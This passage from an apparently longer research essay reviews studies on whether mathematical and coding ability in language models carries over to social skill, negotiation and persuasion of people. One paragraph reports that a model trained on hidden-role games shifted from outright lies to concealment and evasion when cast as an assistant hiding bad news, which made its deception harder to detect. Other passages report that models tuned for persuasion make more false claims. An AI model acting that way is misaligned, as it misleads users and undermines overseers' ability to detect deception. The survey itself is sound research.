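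The correction removes the effect of time but leaves the effect of size, because developers often release a large and a small model together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor in a large collection of scores appeared to mostly reflect the number of weights in each model. The factor disappeared when the analysis treated size separately. A larger model trained on varied text has more capacity to learn about both metals and people, which is a reason to expect it to have both skills. But this doesn't suggest that extra practice on metals would help with people.

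Developers also choose which skills to improve, and they know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch. A company that buys thousands of practice problems in mathematics, coding and science will raise its models' scores in all three, even if practice in one subject doesn't help with the others. Kearns adds that test questions sometimes leak into the training data, and that some companies have published their results selectively. The human studies had less of this problem, because children aren't raised to do well on a particular list of tests.

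The biggest gap is in the coverage of social skills. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with no social category. Krakauer's five benchmarks contain no task in which a model has to persuade someone. The general factor computed from such benchmarks is a weighted sum of mostly technical scores, and no calculation on those scores can show how they would correlate with scores on a social benchmark.

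### Recognising feelings and responding to them

In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 480 items in both English and Chinese. Some items had a right answer. In these, the model had to name an emotion someone was showing or hiding, predict how a person would feel, or judge how serious a crisis was. In other items, the model had to talk with someone who was upset. The researchers rated these conversations by comparing models in pairs, using the Elo system from chess.

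In both languages, OpenAI's GPT-5 came second on the items with right answers, but its conversations ranked last in Chinese and second to last in English. Kimi-k2, a Chinese model, scored well below GPT-5 on those items but came first in English conversation and second in Chinese. GPT-5 won less than 2 percent of the English matchups between the two that didn't end in a draw.

In each language, the published averages for all nine models give a rank correlation of about −0.3 between the two kinds of score. Nine models are too few to distinguish this from zero, but it is far below the 0.68 that Epoch AI found between different kinds of technical benchmark. Even these two parts of what people call emotional intelligence were not clearly correlated.

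One of the conversations shows how this can happen. A woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, another Chinese model, responded to that comparison and put her hurt into words. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then gave her a structured list of options for talking to her husband.

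GPT-5's low rating could reflect a habit from post-training more than a lack of understanding. Its English conversations came second for helping people manage their emotions but last for sounding natural. A developer might be able to change the style without making the model more intelligent, which again suggests that social performance depends on what developers train for. Comforting someone is also different from persuading them, so a list of practical options that may be a poor way to console a wife may still be a good way to convince a plant manager.

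### Predicting what will change someone's mind

A newer benchmark, *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to persuasion. It uses 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". For each discussion, the researchers chose one reply that had earned a delta and one that hadn't, and models had to pick the successful one. In a separate task, models saw the post and one reply, and had to predict the belief, emotion and intent that the poster would express next. For each of these predictions, models chose from four answers, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

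| | Picking the successful reply | Belief | Emotion | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Qwen-3.5-397B | 76% | 80.5% | 41% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 83% | 59% | 80.5% |
| Average of three people | 60% | 70% | 60% | 72.5% |
| Best of three people | 75% | 85% | 65% | 85% |

All the models beat the human average at picking the successful reply, but none matched it at predicting emotion. A model might therefore choose persuasive messages well without being especially good at predicting feelings. The human averages are very rough, because only three people took part and each judged 20 pairs of replies. The successful replies were about 56 percent longer on average, so length offered a clue. When the researchers removed the pairs with the greatest differences in length, accuracy fell slightly but the models' ranking hardly changed.

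Larger models usually did better. Google's Gemma picked the successful reply 60.5 percent of the time with 4 billion weights and 71 percent with 27 billion. This is some evidence that social judgement improves with general ability. But the gains can flatten. Qwen went from 64 to 75 percent between 4 and 35 billion weights, but reached only 76 percent with 397 billion. If persuasion works the same way, greater general ability could make small models much more persuasive but help large ones much less.

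DeepSeek's newest model, V4-Pro, predicted belief, emotion and intent better than its two predecessors but was worse at picking the successful reply. Extra step-by-step reasoning also had mixed effects. It raised the largest Qwen model's score on emotion from 41 to 48.75 percent, while the model's score for picking replies fell from 76 to 73 percent. That drop is only six discussions out of 200, so it could easily be chance. Reasoning models have had much more practice on mathematics and code, and experiments on theory of mind show more fully how that practice affects them.

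Zamani and colleagues tested judgement of other people's arguments, which is only part of persuasion. A persuader also has to produce the message and, in a conversation, respond to the listener's objections, which a good judge of arguments may be unable to do.

Some users of the newest models complain of a similar split. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is an impression from use rather than a measurement, and most models in the two studies of social skill are much older than Astra. Still, it suggests that developers can still release a model whose grasp of people is much weaker than its technical skill.

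### Conversation came before movement

Language models developed in almost the opposite order to the one in this question, where physical skill comes before skill with people. In 2022 they could already write fluent letters and hold long conversations, but they couldn't control a robot. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes SayCan, a Google system from April of that year. Its language model could work out that cleaning up a spill meant fetching a rag and going to the spill, but separate software had to move the robot.

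Models next became good at technical work with symbols, well before they became good at handling objects. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) reported that by July 2025, models were very good at advanced mathematics and coding but still lacked a working understanding of the physical world. A year later, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to handle the movements.

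Progress since then has been fast. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can specify exactly where a robot's gripper should go, although it pauses for several seconds of processing between movements. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, put language models in control of a simulated humanoid robot for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. The models had five practice runs per task before the scored attempts and could save instructions for later use.

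Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. It played a toy piano and used an abacus without fault, and all nine models steered the robot perfectly through a warehouse. Grasping was much harder. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher attempts they put only five dishes in the rack. When they did lift a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed it between its palms.

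Perception also lags behind conversation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When models had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8 percent. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. On the 2,876 visual questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), models also showed consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy.

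These gaps may be closing quickly. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam in six months. The order in which models gained these abilities still limits what we can infer from them. If the language models that are best at design also turn out to be the best at persuasion, their skill with people could come from the conversations in their early training text rather than from engineering.

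A language model can also reach physical goals without being good at moving things. Turbine design is largely calculation, code and written decisions, which language models handle much better than physical chores such as laundry. A model could therefore become an excellent turbine designer while a person or a specialised machine did the assembly, but it would still have learned about people before it learned to design turbines.

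Specialised robot models are closer to the physical-first system. Many are trained on demonstrations in which a person operates the robot by remote control as it does the same task hundreds of times. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* compares the best of these models with GPT-6 Astra on 42 simulated tasks. The specialised models were better at precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack, but Astra was much better at tasks that also needed some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. The specialised models' skill at handling objects had not given them even this modest understanding of what a person was asking for.

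## Training experiments: does practice in one domain help in another?

Specialised robot models differ from language models in so many ways that comparing the two can't show what practice alone does. A better test is to train one model in one domain and measure its performance in another before and after the training. Researchers have run several such experiments on language models, mostly small ones.

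The results matter because developers have few good ways to train social skill directly. A language model rarely gets to try a remark on someone, see the reaction and adjust. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on party games in which players talk, accuse each other and vote. The model played 288 games before each of 180 weight updates, or 51,840 games in all, each with three to five other players. If the other players had been people, with an average of four per game and 20 minutes per game, they would have spent about 69,000 hours playing, which would cost about a million dollars at $15 an hour.

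A large AI company could afford this, but developers rarely train a model only once. The researchers ran the training eleven more times, ten of them in a lighter version, to see how stable the results were. They filled the other seats with AI models instead of people.

A model can also judge a conversation, but He and colleagues regard such judges as noisy and easy to exploit. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) cites an earlier study in which models' scores for persuasiveness didn't match people's judgements well. If practice on mathematics and code also improved social skill, developers could gain that skill with little extra work and without relying on these judges.

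### Long reasoning and other people's beliefs

Most research on this possibility uses tests of theory of mind. In the classic false-belief test, someone puts an object in one place and leaves, and another person moves it. The test-taker has to say where the first person will look for it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of forty newly written versions as six-year-olds do. But small changes could make older models fail. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that someone who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" will expect chocolate, yet it could give the same answer when the bag was transparent. A model may therefore pass by recognising a familiar story.

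In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models three such tests. Five were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Developers train these models heavily on mathematics and code. HiToM uses stories in which some characters lie, with questions about beliefs nested up to four deep, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla believes. ToMATO has questions about what the speakers in a conversation are thinking. ToMBench covers a wide range of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions.

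| Ordinary model / reasoning model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o4-mini | 60.7 / 54.7% | 82.2 / 79.2% | 79.7 / 80.3% |
| GPT-4o / o3 | 60.7 / 74.7% | 82.2 / 81.7% | 79.7 / 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 69.4 / 54.9% | 78.2 / 74.9% | 76.3 / 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off / on | 55.8 / 48.1% | 70.5 / 64.8% | 67.4 / 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off / on | 58.6 / 68.0% | 73.2 / 71.4% | 75.4 / 77.5% |

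The reasoning models scored lower in every pairing on ToMATO and higher in every pairing on ToMBench, mostly by small margins. On HiToM the gaps were larger, and the reasoning models scored higher in some pairings and lower in others. o3's score on HiToM fell from 83.8 percent at the lowest reasoning effort setting to 69.3 percent at the highest, while effort made little difference on the other two tests. Gong and colleagues think this is because long reasoning about someone's beliefs leads a model to abandon a correct initial judgment, whereas the intermediate steps of a mathematical proof can be checked.

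A limit on answer length may explain much of the HiToM result. Where they could, the researchers limited answers to 2,048 tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at that length, so R1 may often have been cut off before reaching a conclusion. The limit would also explain why Qwen3-8B scored 70.6 percent when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, compared with 48.1 percent when they let it continue.

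The format of the test mattered too. When the researchers removed the list of possible answers from HiToM, R1's score rose from 54.9 to 69.1 percent, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7 to 51.0. When given the list, the reasoning models tended to look for a justification for each option. Real conversations don't come with a list of answers, so the original scores may understate how well the reasoning models would do in one.

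The two Qwen pairs also can't show the effect of technical practice, only whether thinking for longer helps the model answer, because its weights are the same whether reasoning is on or off. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are a better comparison, since DeepSeek built both from the same base model and gave R1 much more reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. R1 did better than V3 on one test and worse on two.

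### More reliable answers

Other results are more favourable to reasoning models. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new versions of the altered stories that older models had got wrong. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning on and 7 with it off. In one story, Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, and it corrected itself only when the researchers asked why.

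Every model still did badly on four of the 14 items. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Claude called it "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues argue that the altered version is easy only for someone who can picture the room. The test is so short that a few lucky answers could account for much of Claude's gain.

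The researchers think reasoning made these models more consistent at finding answers they could already sometimes find, and doubt that it gave them a new kind of social understanding. Consistency can matter a great deal when a test requires six correct answers about the same story. A model that gets each question right 90 percent of the time passes about 53 percent of the stories, while one that gets each question right 97 percent of the time passes about 83 percent. A long negotiation may be similar, because one misreading of the other side can undo earlier progress.

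If this is right, technical training could improve persuasion by helping a model use more reliably what it learned about people from the text it was first trained on. That would count as carry-over, but it would be limited because the technical training couldn't supply knowledge missing from that text.

### Practising only mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran a more controlled experiment. They started with a 14-billion-weight base version of Qwen3, which had learned to predict text but had little other training. They trained one copy on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. They trained two others to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems.

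Whether practice in one domain helps in another can depend on the training method as well as the subject practised. The copy that learned by reinforcement improved from 28 to 54 percent in mathematics, and from 30 to 51 percent on average across tests of science, coding, planning and medicine. The copies that imitated solutions also improved at mathematics, but they got much worse at following instructions and answering questions in conversation.

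To measure how much of the improvement reached other kinds of task, Huan and colleagues used a ratio:

transfer = average relative gain on the other tests ÷ average relative gain in mathematics

The relative gain, which is the improvement divided by the starting score, was 29 percent for four tests that need little reasoning, including conversation and instruction-following. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from one test of answering questions in conversation, on which the model's score rose from 10 to 28 percent. Without that test, the relative gain is about 5 percent. The 10 percent starting score is so low that the base model may not have learned to give answers in the expected form, in which case much of this gain has little to do with conversation.

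None of the tests required the model to work out what someone believed or felt, or to change anyone's mind. The experiment is good evidence that mathematical practice helps with other technical questions, but it provides almost no evidence about social skill. In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) found even larger gains between technical subjects. After a model with 3 billion weights practised on algorithm puzzles, its algebra score rose from 24 to 53 percent and its geometry score from 1 to 23 percent. These gains are much larger than those from chess lessons in children's mathematics. But practising algebra barely helped the model with games, and slightly lowered its score on abstract visual puzzles.

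### Practising on stories about beliefs

A developer could train a model for social skill directly, by having it answer questions about stories and using a program to check the answers. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tried this on a model with 7 billion weights. They trained seven versions on different combinations of three theory-of-mind tests and kept a fourth, OpenToM, to evaluate them afterward.

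The models became very good at what they had practised, with accuracy on one test rising from 27 to 92 percent. On OpenToM, however, the trained models scored between 57 and 62 percent, compared with 59 percent for the untrained model when it reasoned step by step. Even a change of format removed most of the benefit. Models that had learned to answer yes-or-no questions about who knew something did hardly better than before when they had to list everyone who knew it.

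After training on HiToM stories with beliefs nested up to three deep, one model got 73 percent of the simplest belief questions right, but 94 percent of those nested four deep, which it had never practised. A person who understood the stories would find the deeper questions harder. The model had probably learned a pattern in the way a program generated the stories and answers, rather than how to understand the stories, and that pattern worked best on the longest questions.

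This result slightly weakens the case against carry-over from mathematics. If practising one theory-of-mind test doesn't help with another, then a reasoning model's poor score on any one of them is weak evidence about its social skill in general. The result also makes a shared method look harder to achieve, because when a procedure that works well in mathematics was used here, the model mostly learned the quirks of its exercises.

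### Party games against other models

Games offer a richer kind of practice because the other players respond. In Werewolves, two werewolves who know each other's roles secretly choose a villager to kill each night. During the day, everyone talks and then votes to execute one player. The villagers must work out who is lying, while the werewolves must persuade them to execute a villager. The rules determine the winner, so nobody has to judge the conversation.

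He et al. trained a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights on Werewolves and two similar games. The model first imitated winning players, then learned by reinforcement from its own wins and losses. Its win rate against Google's much larger Gemma-3-27B rose from 33 to 81 percent. On three new games with hidden roles, its win rate rose from 39 to 54 percent. Some of the skill carried over, though GPT-4o won 58 percent of the new games without this training.

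The gain on new games was also unreliable. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure, the model again won 81 percent of the practised games but only 38 percent of the new ones, about the same as before training. Each figure comes from 360 games, so luck in the games themselves can't explain the 16-point difference from the main run's 54 percent. That 54 percent somewhat overstates the gain, because it comes from the stage of training at which the main run did best on the new games. The ten lighter runs, which the researchers stopped at a fixed point, averaged 46 percent.

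As the main run continued, the model's score rose to 86 percent on the practised games and fell to 45 percent on the new ones. Its speeches had become formulaic, and in one new game it generated "I need to eat some cheese" before making a guess. A developer who watched only the practised games would have concluded that the model was still getting better at dealing with others.

The two sides of these games require different skills, and only the majority side's gains carried over to a new opponent. The majority has to share information and agree on whom to accuse. Its win rate against Qwen3.8-27B, a model the trained player had never played against, rose from 41 percent after the imitation stage to 57 percent after reinforcement. The hidden side has to mislead people, which is closer to what many writers fear from a superintelligence. On that side, the win rate rose from 52 to 74 percent against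 Gemma, the familiar opponent, but stayed at 37.5 percent against Qwen, so the model seems to have learned how to fool Gemma in particular.

The model did carry some habits over from the games. When playing on the hidden side, it learned to tell fewer outright lies and make more accusations that nobody could disprove. Its behavior changed in a similar way when the researchers put it in the role of an assistant with a reason to hide bad news. Between the imitation stage and the end of reinforcement learning, outright falsehoods fell from 47 to 31 percent of conversations, while concealment and evasion rose from 27 to 45 percent. The model was no more truthful overall, but its deception would have been harder to detect.

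### Haggling over prices and meeting times

Practice at bargaining can be scored clearly. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on each of six bargaining tasks. Two tasks were about prices, two about dividing goods, one about an employment contract and one about a meeting time. They then tested every copy on all six tasks.

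For a buyer, the score in one of the price tasks, Marketplace, is the share of the available gain that the buyer keeps:

score = (buyer's limit − agreed price) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

Suppose the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60. If every negotiation ended in a deal, the untrained model's average score of 0.17 on Marketplace would mean paying about $93. After practising Craigslist, the other price task, without practising Marketplace, the model scored 0.49 on Marketplace, or about $80. A copy that had practised Marketplace itself scored 0.84, or about $66.

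This is the largest social carry-over in these experiments, and it is between two versions of nearly the same task. Part of what carried over may be the single habit of opening with a low offer, which is useful in both settings. After training, buyers opened below their own target price 78 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent before.

Practice on one task often did nothing for less similar tasks, or made the model worse at them. Learning to arrange meetings lowered the score for employment contracts from 0.48 to 0.31, and for Craigslist from 0.32 to 0.17. When the researchers trained one model on all six tasks in turn, its average score was 0.63 with an order chosen to benefit from these effects and 0.56 with an order designed to do the opposite. "Social skill" may therefore be a poor name for what these models learned, because a habit that helps in one negotiation can hurt in another.

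Hua and colleagues also tested which part of theory of mind matters to a negotiator. They trained models to write down what the other side probably wanted, choose an action and predict the reply. Models tended to get better deals if they were good at predicting the other side's next action, but not if they were good at inferring its preferences. Many theory-of-mind tests ask what people believe or want, so a model could do well on them and still be a mediocre negotiator.

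General training can beat specialised practice. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 across the six tasks without specialised practice, while the six small specialist models, each tested on its own task, averaged 0.62. But GPT-5.5 differs from them in size, training text and post-training, so we can't tell how much of its lead came from training on mathematics and code.

### Training a persuader on a simulated listener

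Cheng and You trained one model to persuade another. They based their approach on Bayesian persuasion, a theory by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow about how much someone can achieve just by choosing what information to reveal.

Suppose a voter thinks a proposed bridge has a 30 percent chance of paying for itself, and will support it if that chance reaches 50 percent. A campaigner chooses how strict an engineering review will be and promises to publish the result. A perfectly accurate review approves the bridge 30 percent of the time. A more lenient one approves every good bridge and three in seven bad ones, so it approves the bridge 60 percent of the time (30 + 70 × 3/7). After an approval, the chance that the bridge is good is 30/60, or 50 percent, which is just enough to win the voter's support.

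No other review can do better. If the voter knows how the review works and reasons correctly, their belief afterwards must still average 30 percent, so it can reach 50 percent no more than 60 percent of the time. This limit applies however intelligent the campaigner is. It is one of the few exact limits on how much ability can help in persuasion, but it assumes that the voter makes no mistakes. A campaigner who could exploit the voter's errors, or hide how lenient the review was, might do better.

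The experiment was less idealised. A persuader with 3 billion weights argued for a claim over three rounds, and the listener, a version of Llama with 8 billion weights, chose one of seven answers from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The persuader's reward was how far the listener moved towards support. It moved the listener by an average of 0.21 points before training and 0.38 points afterwards. DeepSeek-R1 moved the same listener by 1.27 points without such training.

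Cheng and You didn't test V3 or any other version of R1 without the extra reasoning practice, so R1's lead doesn't establish that technical skill carries over to persuasion. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the lead. A Llama persuader with 70 billion weights moved the listener by 0.44 points, hardly more than the 0.42 for one with 8 billion.

The trained persuader also did better with listeners it had not practised on. Its effect on a Mistral model rose from 1.34 to 1.67 points, and its effect on a Qwen model from 0.80 to 0.86. But replacing Llama with Mistral as the listener increased the untrained persuader's effect by more than a point, several times as much as training did with either of those two. Nobody can say how persuasive such a system is without knowing which of these listeners, if any, resembles a person. The study's 45 human participants only judged whether the listener's changes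 of opinion were reasonable, and nobody tried to persuade them.

### From murder mysteries to mathematics

Skill could also carry over in the other direction. In *MARO*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) had models play murder mysteries, in which each player has a character and a secret, and everyone except the murderer tries to identify the culprit. Their method treats every action by a winning player as a good example and every action by a losing player as a bad one, then adjusts the models' weights accordingly.

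After this training, a model with 7 billion weights typically gained 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points on tests of mathematics and instruction-following, but less on tests of general knowledge. More complicated mysteries produced larger gains in mathematics. Cai and colleagues think the games taught planning and careful reasoning that also help with equations.

The model may not have become better at the games, though. Another model gave the trained players higher marks for communication and staying in character, but trained villagers won less often than untrained villagers against an untrained murderer. They won 26 percent of the time in the simpler mystery, compared with 41 percent for untrained villagers, and 43 percent compared with 58 percent in the harder one. If the training made villagers worse at catching a murderer, the improvement in mathematics isn't good evidence that social skill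 carries over to technical work. That improvement may have come from practice at reading long texts closely, which both tasks require.

### Where the gains stop

| Practised | Tested on | Before | After | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Science, coding, planning, medicine | 30% | 51% | 14 billion | Huan and colleagues |
| Algorithm puzzles | Algebra | 24% | 53% | 3 billion | Stojanovski and colleagues |
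| Theory-of-mind stories | A new theory-of-mind test | 59% | 57–62% | 7 billion | Sarangi and Salam |
| Three hidden-role games | Three new hidden-role games | 39% | 54% (38% in a rerun) | 4 billion | He and colleagues |
| Craigslist prices | Marketplace prices | 0.17 | 0.49 | 4 billion | Hua and colleagues |
| Meeting times | Employment contracts | 0.48 | 0.31 | 4 billion | Hua and colleagues |
| Persuading Llama | Persuading Mistral | 1.34 points | 1.67 points | 3 billion | Cheng and You |
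| Murder mysteries | Mathematics, instruction-following | not comparable | up 2.5–3.3 percentage points | 7 billion | Cai and colleagues |

The largest gains are between tasks that clearly have something in common, as Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of shared elements would predict. The table has no row on whether technical practice improves social skill, because none of these researchers trained a model on technical work alone and measured its social skill before and after. The comparisons of reasoning models come closest, and their results are mixed.

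All the models in the table are tiny by current standards. A small model has room for fewer skills, so new training may be more likely to overwrite old ones, and it probably starts with a cruder understanding of people. He et al. trained a model with 32 billion weights, but it gained no more on new games than smaller ones did. Even that model is far smaller than the leading systems, where carry-over could be much stronger.

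Beating AI partners is also a poor test of the ability to persuade people. Hua and colleagues found that even leading models often revealed private information without being asked and conceded at the first sign of resistance, because developers had trained them to be agreeable. A human seller who needs the money may be much less obliging. Other researchers have trained models to persuade and then tested them on people. This avoids the problem but doesn't isolate the effect of technical practice.

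A direct experiment would be fairly simple. A developer could train one copy of a large model at length on mathematics and code, train another for just as long on something unrelated, such as translation, and then have both talk to voters about the same proposal. This would take about ten thousand people per copy, far fewer than would be needed to train a model to persuade by practicing on human listeners.

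## Randomised experiments in which AI systems persuade people

Researchers have had language models argue with tens of thousands of people about politics, charities and quiz answers, and have measured the effects on those people. A few of these experiments also compare the models with professional persuaders. None has yet had a model trained on mathematics compete with one trained on translation to persuade the same voters.

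### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, an online participant rates a statement, such as a proposed policy, on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree). A computer then randomly assigns the participant to a group. The treatment group exchanges text messages with a model instructed to persuade its members. The control group chats with a model about something neutral or has no conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups' average final ratings.

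An average effect of ten points can mean that everyone moved from 45 to 55, or that one person in five moved by 50 points and the rest didn't move, so it doesn't show that the model converted one person in ten.

Adjusting for people's first ratings makes the results much more precise. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.9, the first ratings account for 81 percent (0.9 squared) of the variation in the second. Adjusting for them leaves 19 percent, so researchers need about a fifth as many people to detect the same effect.

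The researchers pay people to take part, so participants read long messages they might ignore in ordinary life. Some may also say what they think the researchers want to hear.

### Larger models and single messages

If persuasion has steep returns to ability, larger and more capable models should be much more persuasive than smaller ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages of about 150 to 250 words on ten political issues. They tested the messages on 25,982 Americans, some of whom saw no message or one by a human researcher. A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points, and the effect grew with the logarithm of the model's size:

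effect = constant + 1.26 × ln(number of weights)

A model ten times as large was therefore about 2.9 points more persuasive (1.26 × ln 10). Going from 1 billion weights to 10 billion gives the same gain as going from 100 billion to a trillion, although the second step adds a hundred times as many weights. Two of the strongest models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers.

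The small models seem to have been less persuasive mainly because they did the task badly. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the correct side. After they adjusted for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference to persuasiveness. The strongest models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve on this measure. For a single short message, greater ability seems to add a lot of persuasiveness up to basic competence and very little beyond it.

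### Larger models in conversation

A capable model can do more to persuade someone in a conversation than in a single message, because it can answer objections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with adults in the UK and collected 76,977 sets of responses. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o changed people's views 41 percent more than reading a message it had written, and 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with it remained a month later.

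This time the researchers measured a model's scale by the computation used in its first stage of training. A tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2.9 points for single messages, because the two measures of scale differ. Making a model ten times larger and training it on ten times as much text takes a hundred times the computation, which corresponds to a gain of about 3.2 points on the newer estimate.

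Differences in post-training could distort this result, so the researchers gave many of the models the same general conversational training. The gain for each tenfold increase was 1.83 points among these models, but only 0.32 points (95 percent interval −1.18 to 1.85) among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways.

The newer of two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, was 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger difference than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in training computation. OpenAI's methods are not public, so the newer version may have improved because of practice on technical tasks, a change in its conversational style, or something else. Training computation is only a rough measure of general ability, but these results suggest that persuasiveness increases fairly slowly with ability.

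### Training and instructing a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They took 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the listener's opinion had moved, and trained a separate model to predict that movement from the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

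The method added 2.3 points on average to the open models, whose weights anyone can download. It raised a Llama model with 8 billion weights from about 6 to about 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Models that companies had already post-trained gained only about 0.6 points from it. Training open models to imitate the most persuasive conversations made no detectable difference. The largest gain from post-training was 51 percent.

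This is evidence for a shared method, because engineers also improve designs by predicting which candidate will score best and choosing it. But the system only selected among replies. It did not adjust the persuader's weights by trial and error, as developers do when they train models on mathematics, and it had to learn from tens of thousands of human conversations.

The gain was also small for the amount of selection involved. Choosing the best of 12 replies takes about 3.6 bits of optimisation power by Yudkowsky's measure, or about 25 bits over seven replies. The open models gained 2.3 points from this selection. The actual number of bits was lower because the prediction was imperfect.

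Instructions mattered about as much as training. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those given the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the listener's background and stated opinions added only about 0.4 points.

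The methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62 percent of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims were probably a side effect of these methods, because a large Llama model became no more persuasive when told to make things up. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

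Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average. With that combination, about 30 percent of the model's claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average conversation.

### Voters in three elections

The same kind of chatbot can affect different audiences very differently. In experiments published in Nature in December 2025, chatbots argued for a candidate in a national election. Waldron reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, two months before the 2024 US election. One arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

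Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The effects therefore did not depend on hiding that aim. Americans' views may have shifted less because they had already heard so much about both candidates. Even so, the model arguing for Harris had about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

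The American results differ from the others by about six points, nearly twice the gain expected from a hundredfold increase in training computation. The two figures come from different studies and aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that who is being persuaded can matter more than which model is used.

### AI against expert persuaders

Early comparisons between AI and human persuaders were inconclusive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, but the individual results differed by more than chance would explain. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the average is weak evidence of how newer models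 perform in conversation.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against much stronger human persuaders. Listeners discussed one of ten UK policies by text for a median of 14 minutes, without knowing whether their partner was an AI or a person.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
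| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

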